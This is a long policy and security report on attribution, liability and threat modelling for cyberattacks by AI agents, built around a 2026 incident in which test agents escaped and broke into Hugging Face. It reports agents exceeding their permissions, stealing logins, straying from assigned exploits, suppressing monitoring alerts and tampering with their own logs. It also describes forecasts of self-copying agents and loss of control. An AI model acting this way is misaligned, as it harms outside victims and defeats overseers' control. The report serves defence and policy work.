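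Baliga and colleagues do not discuss AI agents. The closest thing in their model to an unintended attack by an agent is a false alarm, in which the defender sees signs of an attack although no suspect chose to attack. They show that reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence. More false alarms weaken it because signs of an attack become weaker evidence against any suspect, and because attacking adds less to the risk of retaliation that a state already faces. The comparison is imperfect, since a false alarm does no damage and an unintended attack may do a lot.

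### "The AI did it" as an excuse

States could already blame private citizens for attacks from their territory. In the Titan Rain campaign of the early 2000s, intruders entered American computer systems through Chinese internet addresses. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* reports that experts suspected the Chinese government but could not rule out rogue Chinese civilians or another country framing China.

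A state could use an AI agent to prepare a similar excuse in advance. It could give the agent an innocent-looking task and leave it to find the intended victim, so that even the agent's logs would make the attack look like an accident. The operators of the GTG-1002 spying campaign had already used a cover story, but to deceive Claude rather than investigators.

The model suggests that attackers prefer to imitate a party the defender already suspects, because the defender then has less reason to suspect the real attacker. Russia used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics, according to American officials. By the same logic, the more often agents attack by accident, the more a state gains by making its own attack look like an accident.

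But the excuse becomes less convincing if states overuse it. Suppose the 20% figure reflects 20 unintended attacks and 80 ordered ones a year. If A and B both order more attacks because nobody retaliates, unintended attacks become a smaller share of the total. The government would start retaliating again once the states ordered about 300 attacks a year, so in this example deterrence would still limit ordered attacks, but at nearly four times the previous number.

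An innocent state can also support its story by opening the agent's records, as OpenAI did when it let METR study the July intrusion. Suppose the government in the example asks A for the records. If guilty states refuse such requests 80% of the time and innocent states refuse 20% of the time, a refusal would raise the probability that A ordered the attack from 64% to 88%, and the government could act.

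Innocent states may have their own reasons to refuse, however, especially if the agent belongs to their armed forces. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, point out that disclosing the software flaws a cyber weapon exploits destroys their value. If innocent states refused 60% of the time, a refusal would raise A's probability only to 70%, and the government would still wait. A state that cooperates might hand over forged records. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, warn that attribution is becoming more vulnerable to machine-generated false signals, though they think existing methods can still work.

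A government could respond to the excuse by deciding its policy before an attack. Baliga and colleagues find that a defender that can commit in advance should retaliate more after clear evidence, but sometimes less after ambiguous evidence. In one example with a single attacker, a defender without a commitment retaliates half the time after either moderate or strong evidence. With a commitment, it retaliates three-quarters of the time after strong evidence and never after moderate evidence. The threat deters so many attacks that moderate evidence is now more likely to be a false alarm.

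*Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) studies a defender that can signal its power to retaliate but may not know who attacked. It finds that even noisy signals can sometimes deter an attacker. Such signals would not prevent an unintended attack, because nobody has decided to attack, but they could still deter a state that is considering an attack and planning to blame its software.

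### Forecasts of lost control and escalation

The larger fear is that an agent escapes the control of the state that built it and sets off a conflict nobody wanted. Dubber and Lazar define such military AI cyber agents as systems that plan and carry out cyber operations entirely by themselves. When they wrote in 2025, there was no public evidence that anyone had deployed one. They argued that existing tools could handle every stage of an attack except the last, in which the agent has to decide for itself how to achieve its goal inside the victim's network.

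They forecast that states will rush such agents into service before testing them properly. An agent might then copy itself across the world's networks and survive until defenders had found every copy. They also expect smaller powers to be attracted to an automatic "cyber dead hand", which would retaliate without human input if an enemy destroyed the government or cut it off from the internet. Such a system would make mistaken blame much more dangerous because it might act as soon as the evidence passed 75%, whereas the government in the example above has time to ask A for records.

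In *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, Ee, Rosen and colleagues consider systems that could run complex attacks on well-defended networks for weeks or months without continuous human oversight. They give 2028–2030 as a reasonable guess for when such systems become feasible, based on what they call a naive extrapolation of recent trends in how long a task AI agents can complete. They identify two unlikely but potentially catastrophic risks: a lasting loss of control over such agents, and accidental escalation from a cyberattack to a nuclear crisis.

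The escalation risk arises because conventional and nuclear forces increasingly share satellites and networks. An agent sent to disrupt ordinary military communications might also disable part of an enemy's nuclear command system. The enemy could mistake this for the start of a first strike and have only minutes to decide what to do. Ee and colleagues add that a criminal group's agent, or one that nobody controls, could cause the same damage during a period of tension, and the victim might blame a rival state.

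An invented scenario set in 2029 illustrates the loss of control. A secret American AI spying agent escapes from a test, and months later an unidentified attacker begins breaking into cloud companies. Western researchers blame the Chinese military until Chinese researchers report attacks on Chinese companies. American intelligence analysts recognise the agent's methods but cannot tell the public.

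The historical evidence on escalation is more reassuring than these forecasts. Ee and colleagues acknowledge that decades of cyberattacks between rival states have rarely led to serious escalation. NotPetya, destructive Russian malware that spread around the world, caused billions of dollars of damage, but no state treated it as grounds for war. Senior American commanders have judged the cyber threat to their current nuclear command systems to be fairly minimal, partly because the old equipment has few connections, though modernisation is likely to add more.

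There is better evidence that attacks can spread further than their makers intended. NotPetya also hit Russian companies, including the oil producer Rosneft. Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment, infected computers in several other countries. People ordered both attacks and lost control only of where the malware spread.

The July 2026 intrusion supports the first step of the forecasts, since agents left a test and attacked an outsider without orders, but it does not support the later steps. The agents depended on OpenAI's computers, most of them stopped when their runs ended, and no government had to decide whether to retaliate. Ee and colleagues consider a lasting loss of control unlikely with early systems, which would have to pay for their own computing power and resist their developers' attempts to shut them down.

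### Responsibility for attacks from a state's territory

International law makes a state responsible for what its armed forces and intelligence agencies do, even when they exceed their orders, and for what private groups do on its instructions or under its direction or control. Blaming the AI is therefore a weak legal excuse for a state whose military AI agent strays from its mission. Ee and colleagues argue that a state should hold its AI agents to much the same legal standard as people doing the same work.

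A private company's agent is a harder case. If the government played no part in the attack, it is not responsible for the attack itself, but it may have failed in a separate duty of due diligence. This duty requires a state to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to other states from activities on its territory. (Whether the company must pay is a separate question.)

Ee and colleagues treat due diligence as a binding duty and say states increasingly accept that it applies to cyber operations. France, Germany and Japan have accepted such a duty, but Britain and Israel have said that international law has not yet established one for cyberspace. The UN's norms for responsible behaviour online include cooperation between states over dangerous incidents, but they are voluntary.

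Even where the duty applies, it may not cover harm that nobody could have foreseen. That defence has been weaker since July 2026, because governments now know that a badly contained agent may attack outsiders. But no government can watch every agent that small companies leave running. The duty is more practical once a victim has warned the state that an attack is coming from a particular data centre. The victim then needs to identify only the machines, and can ask the state to stop them without accusing it of ordering the attack.

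In 2010, the American security experts Richard Clarke and Robert Knake proposed a much stricter rule, under which governments would be responsible for every cyberattack from their territory, whether or not they approved it. Governments could then no longer excuse an attack by blaming an AI, but Baliga and colleagues object to retaliating on evidence as weak as a server's location. Under Clarke and Knake's rule, the United Arab Emirates would have had to answer for the teenagers' attack in 1998.

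Ee and colleagues suggest that states consider holding one another strictly liable for high-risk operations with autonomous agents, which would make the deploying state responsible even for damage it could not foresee. Compensation would be a safer remedy than retaliation, because a state that later learns it blamed the wrong party can return the money.

### Hotlines and early warnings

A government that loses control of an agent could prevent a wrongful reprisal by warning the states the agent might attack. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and in 2013 the US and Russia extended it to serious cyber incidents. In 2024, after relations had broken down over Ukraine, the Kremlin said the line was not in use.

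Ee and colleagues propose that states agree in advance on shared procedures for reporting agents that behave abnormally and on how to shut down a rogue system. They suggest starting with direct talks between the US and China. They also want states to promise not to use autonomous agents against hospitals, power grids or nuclear command systems. Dubber and Lazar doubt that a complete ban on such agents would work, because states could develop them secretly and criminals would ignore it.

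A warning system also depends on the operator knowing what its agent has done. OpenAI identified its agents as the source of the activity on Hugging Face's servers nine days after they first ran commands there. A warning after nine days might be soon enough to stop a government from imposing sanctions on the wrong country, but it would be far too late in a nuclear crisis, since a Russian missile takes about 25 minutes to reach the United States.

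The operator must also be willing to admit the mistake. A state that had lost a secret weapon, like the one in the 2029 scenario, would have to reveal that the weapon existed and accept some blame for the damage. It might prefer to stay silent while the victim accused someone else.

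## Holding developers and operators liable

Nobody can imprison an AI agent, but a person or company chose to run it. Courts and regulators could therefore threaten to punish whoever was able to prevent the attack. A company that expects to pay for its agents' break-ins has a reason to spend money on containing those agents.

In *When the attacker has no human left to catch*, Werner, a consultant at the security company Trend Micro, argues that an organisation is accountable for building a system that can act by itself, for testing it with fewer constraints and for failing to contain it. Werner accepts that the AI acted on its own in the July 2026 intrusion but considers this irrelevant to who is responsible, since nobody would accept that excuse from a bank whose fraud-detection software froze every customer's account.

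The bank comparison works well for compensation but less well for criminal charges. Customers could demand their money back and a regulator could fine the bank, but no prosecutor would charge it with theft, because nobody there meant to take anything. Laws against hacking raise the same problem of intent.

### Intent and the Morris worm

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which carries criminal penalties and lets victims sue. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) sets out its main offences, which include intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation and obtaining information, and knowingly sending code and thereby intentionally causing damage. In practice, almost any computer connected to the internet counts as protected.

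The best-known case on how much intent the law requires began in November 1988, when Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm to demonstrate weaknesses in network security. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another, and his got in by exploiting software flaws and guessing passwords.

Morris had tried to keep the worm from overloading anything. It checked whether each computer already had a copy, and normally did not copy itself if the computer reported one. But he worried that administrators would fake this report, so he programmed the worm to copy itself anyway every seventh time. He badly underestimated how often it would check, and computers at universities and military sites crashed or stopped responding. Morris and a friend sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the network was too clogged to deliver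 it in time.

A jury convicted Morris, who appealed, arguing that the government had not proved he meant to cause damage. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the appeals court upheld the conviction, holding that "intentionally", in the law as it then stood, applied to the access and not to the damage. It was enough that Morris had meant to enter other people's computers without permission. His sentence was three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

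Schneier asks why OpenAI does not face charges under the same law, and how its case differs from the Morris worm, which was also an experiment that escaped the lab. Morris wrote his program to break into strangers' computers and was surprised only by the damage, whereas OpenAI was surprised by the break-in itself. The company had told its agents to attack practice programs through a specified weakness, and nobody is known to have wanted them to break into Hugging Face.

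Cohen and colleagues suggest that another CFAA offence might get around this. It covers someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". They suggest that a prosecutor could call it reckless to run a hacking model with its safeguards off and a route to the internet. But in the wording they quote, recklessness applies only to the damage, so the prosecutor would still have to prove intentional access.

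One of their precedents has the same limitation. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a court allowed a claim that Porsche had broken the CFAA by sending out a software update that caused unintended damage, but Porsche had at least meant the update to reach the cars.

### An agent's own decision to break in

Some of the July agents wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was off limits, which would be damning evidence against a human hacker. Under American law, a company can be liable for crimes its employees commit in the course of their work. But an AI agent is not an employee or a legal person, and no court has decided whether its reasoning can count as its operator's knowledge.

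Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal non-profit, sued OpenAI under California law on 29 September over the intrusion into Hugging Face's systems. According to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, the lawsuit alleges that the agents "knowingly" entered those systems without permission, and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access, either knowingly or through wilful blindness.

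Wilful blindness means deliberately avoiding facts that would reveal wrongdoing. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) cites *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 Supreme Court decision that requires the defendant to believe that a fact is probably true and to take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. OpenAI's staff noticed their agents' message board in May and let a hacking test continue after an alert in June. That looks more like misjudging a warning than avoiding one, and carelessness is not enough for wilful blindness.

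Alston & Bird considers three situations:

- If a person tells an agent to hack, the agent is simply that person's tool. This covers directed and delegated attacks.
- If a person gives a capable agent vague instructions, a court may ask how foreseeable the break-in was.
- If an agent does something that neither its developer nor its operator could have anticipated, criminal intent is very hard to prove.

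The third situation applies only if nobody had any warning. A company that ignored earlier incidents or disabled safety controls would find it harder to argue that it was surprised. Every publicised escape weakens that defence for the next company, as the July intrusion did for the whole industry.

Governments have not closed the gap in the criminal law. An executive order of June 2026 directed US prosecutors to prioritise hacking cases that involve AI, but it created no new offence. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* identifies a possible gap in Britain's 1990 hacking law and raises the question of when negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause real harm should be a crime.

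### Negligence, strict liability and regulation

Some civil claims do not require proof of intent. In a negligence claim, the victim must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and caused damage as a result. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* notes that foreseeability could become easier to argue if AI agents break into more systems.

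There was some evidence of the danger before July. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* points out that the paper introducing ExploitGym, the hacking test, came out in May. In that paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 210 of the hidden flags, but 90 did not count because it had used a weakness other than the assigned one. This showed that agents would stray from their instructions, though not that they would attack another company. OpenAI's own records are stronger evidence, since they show that one of its agents used a stranger's Hugging Face login in May to look for a missing file.

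Since 1 January 2026, California law has also barred a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously, as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports. The law applies only to civil cases, and the victim still has to prove the rest of its claim.

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. American courts have traditionally applied this rule to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives. Regulatory duties, by contrast, apply before anyone suffers harm, so a company could break a containment rule by running a badly isolated test even if no agent escaped.

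Some invented numbers show how these rules differ. Suppose proper containment for a series of tests costs $2 million. Without it, there is a 10% chance that agents escape and do $50 million of harm to outsiders. Containment cuts that chance to 1%, which reduces the expected harm by $4.5 million, from $5 million to $0.5 million.

A court could find a developer negligent for skipping containment that would have cost less than the expected harm it prevented. The American judge Learned Hand proposed this test for negligence in 1947. A developer that expects to pay for the harm will buy such containment under either negligence or strict liability.

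The two rules differ in who pays the remaining $0.5 million. Suppose the tests are worth $2.3 million to the developer. Under negligence, a developer that pays for containment owes nothing if agents escape anyway, so it gains $0.3 million by going ahead. Under strict liability, it expects to lose $0.2 million and cancels the tests.

Cancelling the tests is the right result if only the developer benefits from them. But the public can also learn from tests of hacking ability that a model is dangerous. If that warning is worth another $1 million to outsiders, strict liability leads the developer to cancel tests that would have done more good than harm.

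In July, OpenAI was both developer and operator. When the developer and operator are separate organisations, the developer controls how the model is trained and the operator usually controls its permissions and network access. If only one of them is liable, the other has less reason to be careful.

### When liability does not pay for containment

Liability affects a company's decision the way expected punishment affects a criminal's in Becker's formula. The decision depends on how much the company expects to pay, which may be far less than the harm it expects to cause. The first three cases below use the same 10% and 1% chances of an escape. The last is a rarer disaster, with a 0.1% chance without containment and 0.01% with it.

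| Case | Expected payment without containment | Expected payment with containment | Saving | Worth $2 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer that can pay the full $50 million | $5 million | $0.5 million | $4.5 million | Yes |
| Operator with only $5 million | $0.5 million | $0.05 million | $0.45 million | No |
| Operator that victims identify one time in five | $1 million | $0.1 million | $0.9 million | No |
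| Developer with $1 billion that risks $50 billion of harm | $1 million | $0.1 million | $0.9 million | No |

The second case may become common, because a small company can now run agents that could do far more damage than it could pay for. Compulsory insurance would help. An insurer that had to cover the full $50 million would charge at least $5 million for uncontained tests and perhaps as little as $0.5 million for contained ones. The operator would then have to contain its agents or cancel the tests.

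In the third case, a court could multiply the damages by five to make up for the operators that nobody finds. This works only if the operator can pay $250 million.

In the fourth case, containment costs $2 million and prevents $45 million of expected harm, but the developer still does better without it. The developer can lose no more than the $1 billion it has, so the other $49 billion of harm does not affect its decision. Compensation may also mean little to the victims of a disaster on that scale, especially if people have died.

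The developer of an open-weight model cannot contain it once it is running on somebody else's machine, and the person running it may have removed its safeguards. If only operators are liable, victims will often recover little or nothing, because many operators will be poor or impossible to find. If developers are liable for everything their models do, they may stop releasing them. That would also hurt defenders. Hugging Face, for example, relied on an open-weight model to analyse the July attack.

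Fining operators for missing containment can deter them when the threat of damages doesn't. Suppose a regulator inspects half of all operators and fines those without proper containment $5 million. Skipping containment then costs an average of $2.5 million in fines, so even an operator with only $5 million will pay $2 million to comply. The fine works because an operator risks it on every uncontained test but owes damages only after the one in ten that goes wrong.

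The regulator would have to know who was running agents and what containment was good enough. Judging containment is difficult even for the companies, since the controls OpenAI added after July failed to keep another agent off the internet in September.

### Investigations and lawsuits since July

Hugging Face contacted the FBI before it knew whose agents were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In July, Combs (2026) reported in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* that the FBI had declined to comment. No criminal charges or legal settlement had become public by early December.

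Hugging Face, the main victim, has not sued OpenAI. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Clem Delangue, instead wanted complete records of the agents' activity and $100 million worth of computing power. Private lawsuits are limited in practice because they depend on a victim that is willing to sue. Kahn and Forlini's *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (2026) reports that OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face and, after the attack, gave it access to a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer restrictions on security work.

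State and federal officials have been more aggressive. On 4 August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all its records of the breach (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry and called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*).

The US Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible breaches of consumer protection law. According to CBS News, the agency wanted documents about safety incidents and safeguards. Axios reported later that month that the commission was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives.

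In its lawsuit, LASST asks for a court order against further unauthorised access. LASST was not a target of the attack, but says it had to divert work and resources to respond. It will have to persuade the court that this gives it a right to sue. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the most serious case so far. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and that its tests are a public nuisance, meaning a danger to rights that the whole community shares. Neither claim requires proof that anyone at OpenAI intended the break-in.

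Bonta alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of many. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* that the complaint also covers incidents at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and at RubyGems, a library of shared software. The complaint also alleges that agents took data from Australian government websites. No court has ruled on these allegations.

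California is seeking court-ordered changes, any profits from the alleged violations, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its business. If the court counted one violation for each of the roughly 700 agents in the attack, each defendant would owe $1.75 million, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. The total could be enormous if the court instead counted every user who had read a misleading statement. A court order could matter more than the penalties because it could require containment regardless of their size.

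OpenAI replied that California's suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the company pointed to its technical report, the independent investigation, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. OpenAI has also been isolating its test environments more thoroughly, restricting internet access and adding monitoring, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

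OpenAI announced many of these changes before anyone had sued it, so the lawsuits cannot have caused them. The prospect of a lawsuit may have contributed, as may embarrassment and the fact that agents had taken control of some of OpenAI's own systems.

### Whether liability discourages disclosure

Liability could also make companies less willing to look for incidents and report them. After OpenAI's announcement in July, Anthropic reviewed its own security tests and found that its models had broken into three organisations' systems. Cohen and colleagues note that two of the three had not detected the activity. They found out because Anthropic checked its records and told them, and a company facing a large claim might prefer not to do either.

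California's lawsuit gives companies some reason to be cautious about what they disclose, because the state is using OpenAI's own publications against it. Boone reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and a research report the company published a month later.

The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious incidents. They would need to read complete transcripts, interview staff, run the models involved and search the training data. A plaintiff's lawyers would want much the same evidence. If a company refuses to provide it, METR has no legal power to demand it.

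But companies may not disclose everything when disclosure is voluntary. According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. Liability can also encourage companies to keep good records. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document every decision about safeguards before making it, because a written risk assessment can help defend them against a charge of recklessness.

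A legal duty to report incidents could reduce the conflict if concealing an incident cost more than reporting it. Suppose a company finds an intrusion for which it would owe $50 million in damages, and there is a one in three chance that the victim will discover it anyway. Staying silent would cost the company about $17 million on average, $33 million less than reporting. Reporting would be cheaper only if the penalty for concealment exceeded $100 million, on top of the damages.

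A legislature could instead reduce the damages for companies that report promptly. Without a penalty for concealment, it would have to cut those damages below $17 million to have the same effect, leaving the victim to bear about two-thirds of its loss. Neither approach would influence a small operator that never reads its agents' logs, because it would not know of any incident to report or conceal.

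## Building a threat model without a motive

A defender who doesn't know who might attack, or why, can still work out what an intruder could reach from a given machine and how much harm it could do there. Cyderes recommends building threat models this way, by mapping what is reachable from every foothold an intruder could gain and then considering what each trusted boundary would expose if it failed.

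The method has five steps:

1. List the points where an agent could start, including the organisation's own AI agents.
2. Map what is reachable from each of them, through permitted connections and through known or possible weaknesses.
3. Rank what is reachable by the harm that misuse would do.
4. Assume that each trusted boundary fails in turn, and redraw the map.
5. Decide what to separate, what to watch and what to make recoverable.

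The map matters because connections that look harmless can combine into an attack path. During the July intrusion, an agent on a Hugging Face dataset-processing server used the server's login to read a secret belonging to an access-management tool. With that secret, it listed about 54 other destinations. Agents also used stolen credentials to add an outside machine to the company's private network, which got them past the protection around its source code. OpenAI warns that such paths may not be apparent to anyone who assesses each weakness separately.

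### Two methods that start from harm

Engineers who protect physical systems already have methods that start from the damage an attack could cause. One is consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering (CCE), which Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, developed for infrastructure such as power grids. CCE assumes that a skilled and persistent attacker will eventually get in.

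A CCE team first chooses the few events that the organisation could not tolerate, such as a city losing power for weeks. It traces the equipment, software, suppliers and people involved in each event, then works out what access and information an attacker would need to cause it. Finally, the team looks for changes that would make the event impossible or survivable, preferably ones that no software can override, such as a mechanical valve.

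CCE still assumes an attacker who is trying to cause the disaster, though analysts don't need to know the attacker's reason. It can therefore miss harm that an agent causes by accident.

STPA-Sec, which William Young and Nancy Leveson of MIT proposed in 2013, covers accidents better because it grew out of a method for analysing them. The analyst lists the losses the organisation can't accept, then draws who or what controls each process and what information they act on. Any command might do harm in four ways: the controller doesn't give it when it is needed, gives it when it isn't, gives it at the wrong time, or continues it too long or stops it too soon. The analyst then looks for possible causes of each, such as a break-in, a broken sensor or a tired operator.

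A case from Oldsmar, Florida, shows why it helps to treat these causes together. In February 2021, an operator at a water treatment plant there noticed that the setting for lye, a caustic chemical, had jumped more than a hundredfold, and changed it back. Officials said the plant had been hacked. The FBI later said it could not confirm this, and a former city manager blamed an employee's mistake. A limit on how much lye the equipment could add would have protected the town whether the cause was a hack or a mistake.

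### A water utility and its likely attackers

Cyderes lists county water utilities among the organisations that a stray agent could reach and that have nobody to investigate an attack. Suppose a small utility serves 20,000 people. It has a customer website, an office network with a billing system, and a control network that runs the pumps and adds disinfectant. A data server copies readings from the plant to the office, and an equipment supplier can log in remotely to service the controls.

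The utility also uses an AI agent to draft its monthly water-quality report from the readings on the data server. Whoever set it up gave the agent an administrator login because the restricted login kept producing errors.

An assessor who starts a utility's threat model with likely attackers might think of three. A ransomware gang would lock the billing system, so offline backups come first. Hackers who want publicity would look for a way into the controls from the internet, so securing the supplier's login comes next. A resentful former employee might still have a working password, so the utility should close old accounts.

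These are sensible precautions. Mittelsteadt and colleagues mention an attack on Mexican government bodies and water utilities, discovered in February 2026, in which attackers used OpenAI and Anthropic models together. But nothing on the assessor's list would lead the utility to look at its reporting agent. A different assessor, who expected a hostile state to poison the water, would have put the disinfectant first. The list depends heavily on which enemies the assessor thinks of.

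### The same utility by reachability and harm

Now suppose the assessor ignores the attackers and scores each kind of harm: 5 for losing the billing system, 30 for stopping the pumps and 100 for adding a dangerous dose of disinfectant. The data server connects the office to the control network, so anyone who takes it over can reach both the pumps and the dosing equipment.

| Starting point | Billing (5) | Pumps (30) | Dosing (100) | Total harm within reach |
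|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff laptop | Yes | Yes | Yes | 135 |
| Customer website | Yes | No | No | 5 |
| Supplier's remote login | No | Yes | Yes | 130 |
| Reporting agent | No | Yes | Yes | 130 |

The agent that writes a monthly report can do about as much harm as the supplier that services the controls. The four totals add up to 400, and the assessor can compare possible measures by how much each would reduce that sum.

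| Measure | Place on the attacker-based list | Harm removed if done alone | Harm left after this and the measures above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dosing pump too small to deliver a dangerous dose | Not on it | 285 | 115 |
| A one-way link, so that readings can leave the control network but nothing can enter | Not on it | 260 | 45 |
| A supplier login that works only when staff switch it on | Second | 130 | 10 |
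| Offline backups of the billing system | First | 8 | 2 |

The order has changed a great deal. The backups drop from first place to last, and the two best measures were not on the original list. The small pump reduces the dosing score from 100 to 5 for all three starting points that reach it. (The remaining 5 is for too little disinfectant, which staff would catch in their daily samples.)

The scores are invented, and adding them up is crude. But the small pump would still rank first even if the assessor cut the score for a dangerous dose from 100 to 80.

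STPA-Sec reveals a danger that the map misses. If the utility gives its agent a login that lets it read the plant's data but change nothing, the agent could still, without breaking into anything, report that disinfectant levels are low when they are normal. An operator who trusted the report might then raise the dose. The remedy is a rule that operators check the plant's own instruments before they change a dose.

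### When a boundary fails

In the first table, the website looks fairly safe because a firewall separates it from the office network. If the firewall fails, an intruder on the website can reach everything a staff laptop can, and the harm within reach rises from 5 to 135. Once the utility has taken all four measures, the same failure does not increase the harm within reach.

The new measures can also fail. If a technician in a hurry replaced the one-way link with an ordinary cable, the laptop and the agent would regain access to the controls. Each could then do 35 points of harm there instead of 130, because the small pump would still limit the dose.

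OpenAI's test environment depended too much on one boundary. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (2026), Horatau, a security engineer, describes the escape as a classic isolation failure, because the agents were separated from one another but could all reach a shared service with network access. Web browsers also run untrusted code in sandboxes, but Horatau points out that their designers assume the sandbox will eventually fail and add other defences to limit the damage.

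A reachability map also goes out of date quickly. OpenAI notes that gaps often come from several unrelated changes over days or weeks, and recommends using AI agents to keep testing whether the most important boundaries still hold. A water utility would have to do this testing carefully, because a probing agent could disrupt old control equipment. The utility could test whether anything in the office can reach the control network without letting the agent probe the control network itself. The testing agent would also belong on the list of starting points.

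### Deciding what to do first

Motive used to help defenders decide what they could ignore. Without it, they need another way to prioritize the list of everything an intruder could reach, which might otherwise be too long to be useful. The utility ranked its measures without considering motive. The company that makes control units for power grids could sort the several hundred problems from a STRIDE review in a similar way, starting with those on a path to the system that signs its software updates.

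In a badly divided network, almost everything can be reached from everywhere, so the map helps little with ranking. The first job is then to divide the network properly.

Ranking by harm has a different weakness, which is that it favours rare disasters over frequent nuisances. Suppose the utility has a one in ten chance each year of a ransomware attack that would cost it $200,000. The expected loss is $20,000 a year. If backups cost $5,000 a year and prevent most of that loss, the utility should buy them, even though they came last in the table.

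That calculation requires knowing something about ransomware gangs, so Cyderes would keep adversary profiles for attacks with a person behind them. A profile helps predict the target of a directed or delegated attack, and can also suggest combinations of actions that appear separately on a map. A saboteur might stop the pumps during a heatwave and falsify the readings to hide it, whereas an agent looking for a missing file would have no reason to do both.

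### What agents tend to look for

A defender may not know an agent's objective, but agents with very different objectives often seek similar things. The July intrusion and the episodes before it suggest where agents might look for those things.

| What agents look for | Where an organisation may have it | What agents did in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Code, public datasets, servers' settings | Collected 14 Hugging Face logins from a public dataset |
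| Network access | Package services, relays, private networks | Reached the internet through OpenAI's package service |
| Computing power and outside machines | Test applications, file-processing servers | Used a customer's application at Modal as a base |
| Test answers and similar data | Private datasets, records of earlier tests | Downloaded private files about hacking tests |

The evidence is strongest for credentials and network access. In July, the agents seem to have sought outside machines mainly as places to work from rather than for heavy computation, so their behavior only partly supports the older prediction about computing power. The list also comes largely from agents in hacking tests.

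A water utility has no test answers and little computing power, but it has logins and poorly guarded machines. An agent is therefore more likely to use its systems for some other goal than to want anything from the utility itself. That could still do harm. In early July, agents overloaded OpenAI's package service until it stopped working, and they could do the same to a server that runs pumps.

The assessor can use this to adjust the ranking. Suppose agents are three times as likely to start from the supplier's login as from any other point, because logins often leak. The small dosing pump still ranks first, but restricting the supplier's login moves ahead of the one-way link because it now removes 105 points of weighted harm, compared with 70 for the link.

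### An organisation's own agents

Many organisations already have AI agents inside their networks, with real logins and permission to act. In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat all advanced models as insider risks (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*). He reasoned that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control, even if it isn't malicious, and that a provider's assurances do not relieve the company of responsibility.

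Nadella wants to separate "the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". In practice, the controls on what a model can reach and do would be outside the model. The seven principles include never letting a model check its own work, keeping tamper-proof records of every meaningful action, and promptly telling those affected when something goes wrong. An authorised person should also be able to stop a model mid-task, which Nadella compares to an emergency brake.

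Microsoft sells security products, so it stands to gain if companies accept this argument, but the July intrusion supports much of it. Agents obtained administrator logins they weren't meant to have, and some tried to tamper with the records of their own actions.

Companies also manage human insiders by vetting them, paying them, threatening to dismiss them and watching for grievances, but these methods don't carry over easily to an AI agent. Companies can still use practical controls, such as giving each agent its own identity and only the access its job requires. At the water utility, that means replacing the reporting agent's administrator login with one that can only read the data.

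A company can also have another model review risky actions before they happen. OpenAI offers this in Codex, where the reviewing model can block an action or ask the user to confirm it. In preliminary experiments on a set of the July runs, OpenAI found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. But the reviewer can also make mistakes, so the company still needs limits that don't depend on it.

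A shutdown mechanism helps only if someone uses it, and OpenAI's staff let a hacking test continue after the alert in June. Rob T. Lee, writing for the security training organisation SANS, describes an arrangement in which every agent has a named human owner and someone has authority in advance to shut it down. An organisation using agents also has to know that stopping them is safe. The utility can stop a report-writing agent at any time, but stopping an agent halfway through a change to the pumps might leave them in a dangerous state, which is a good reason not to let agents make those changes.

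### Detecting what an intruder does

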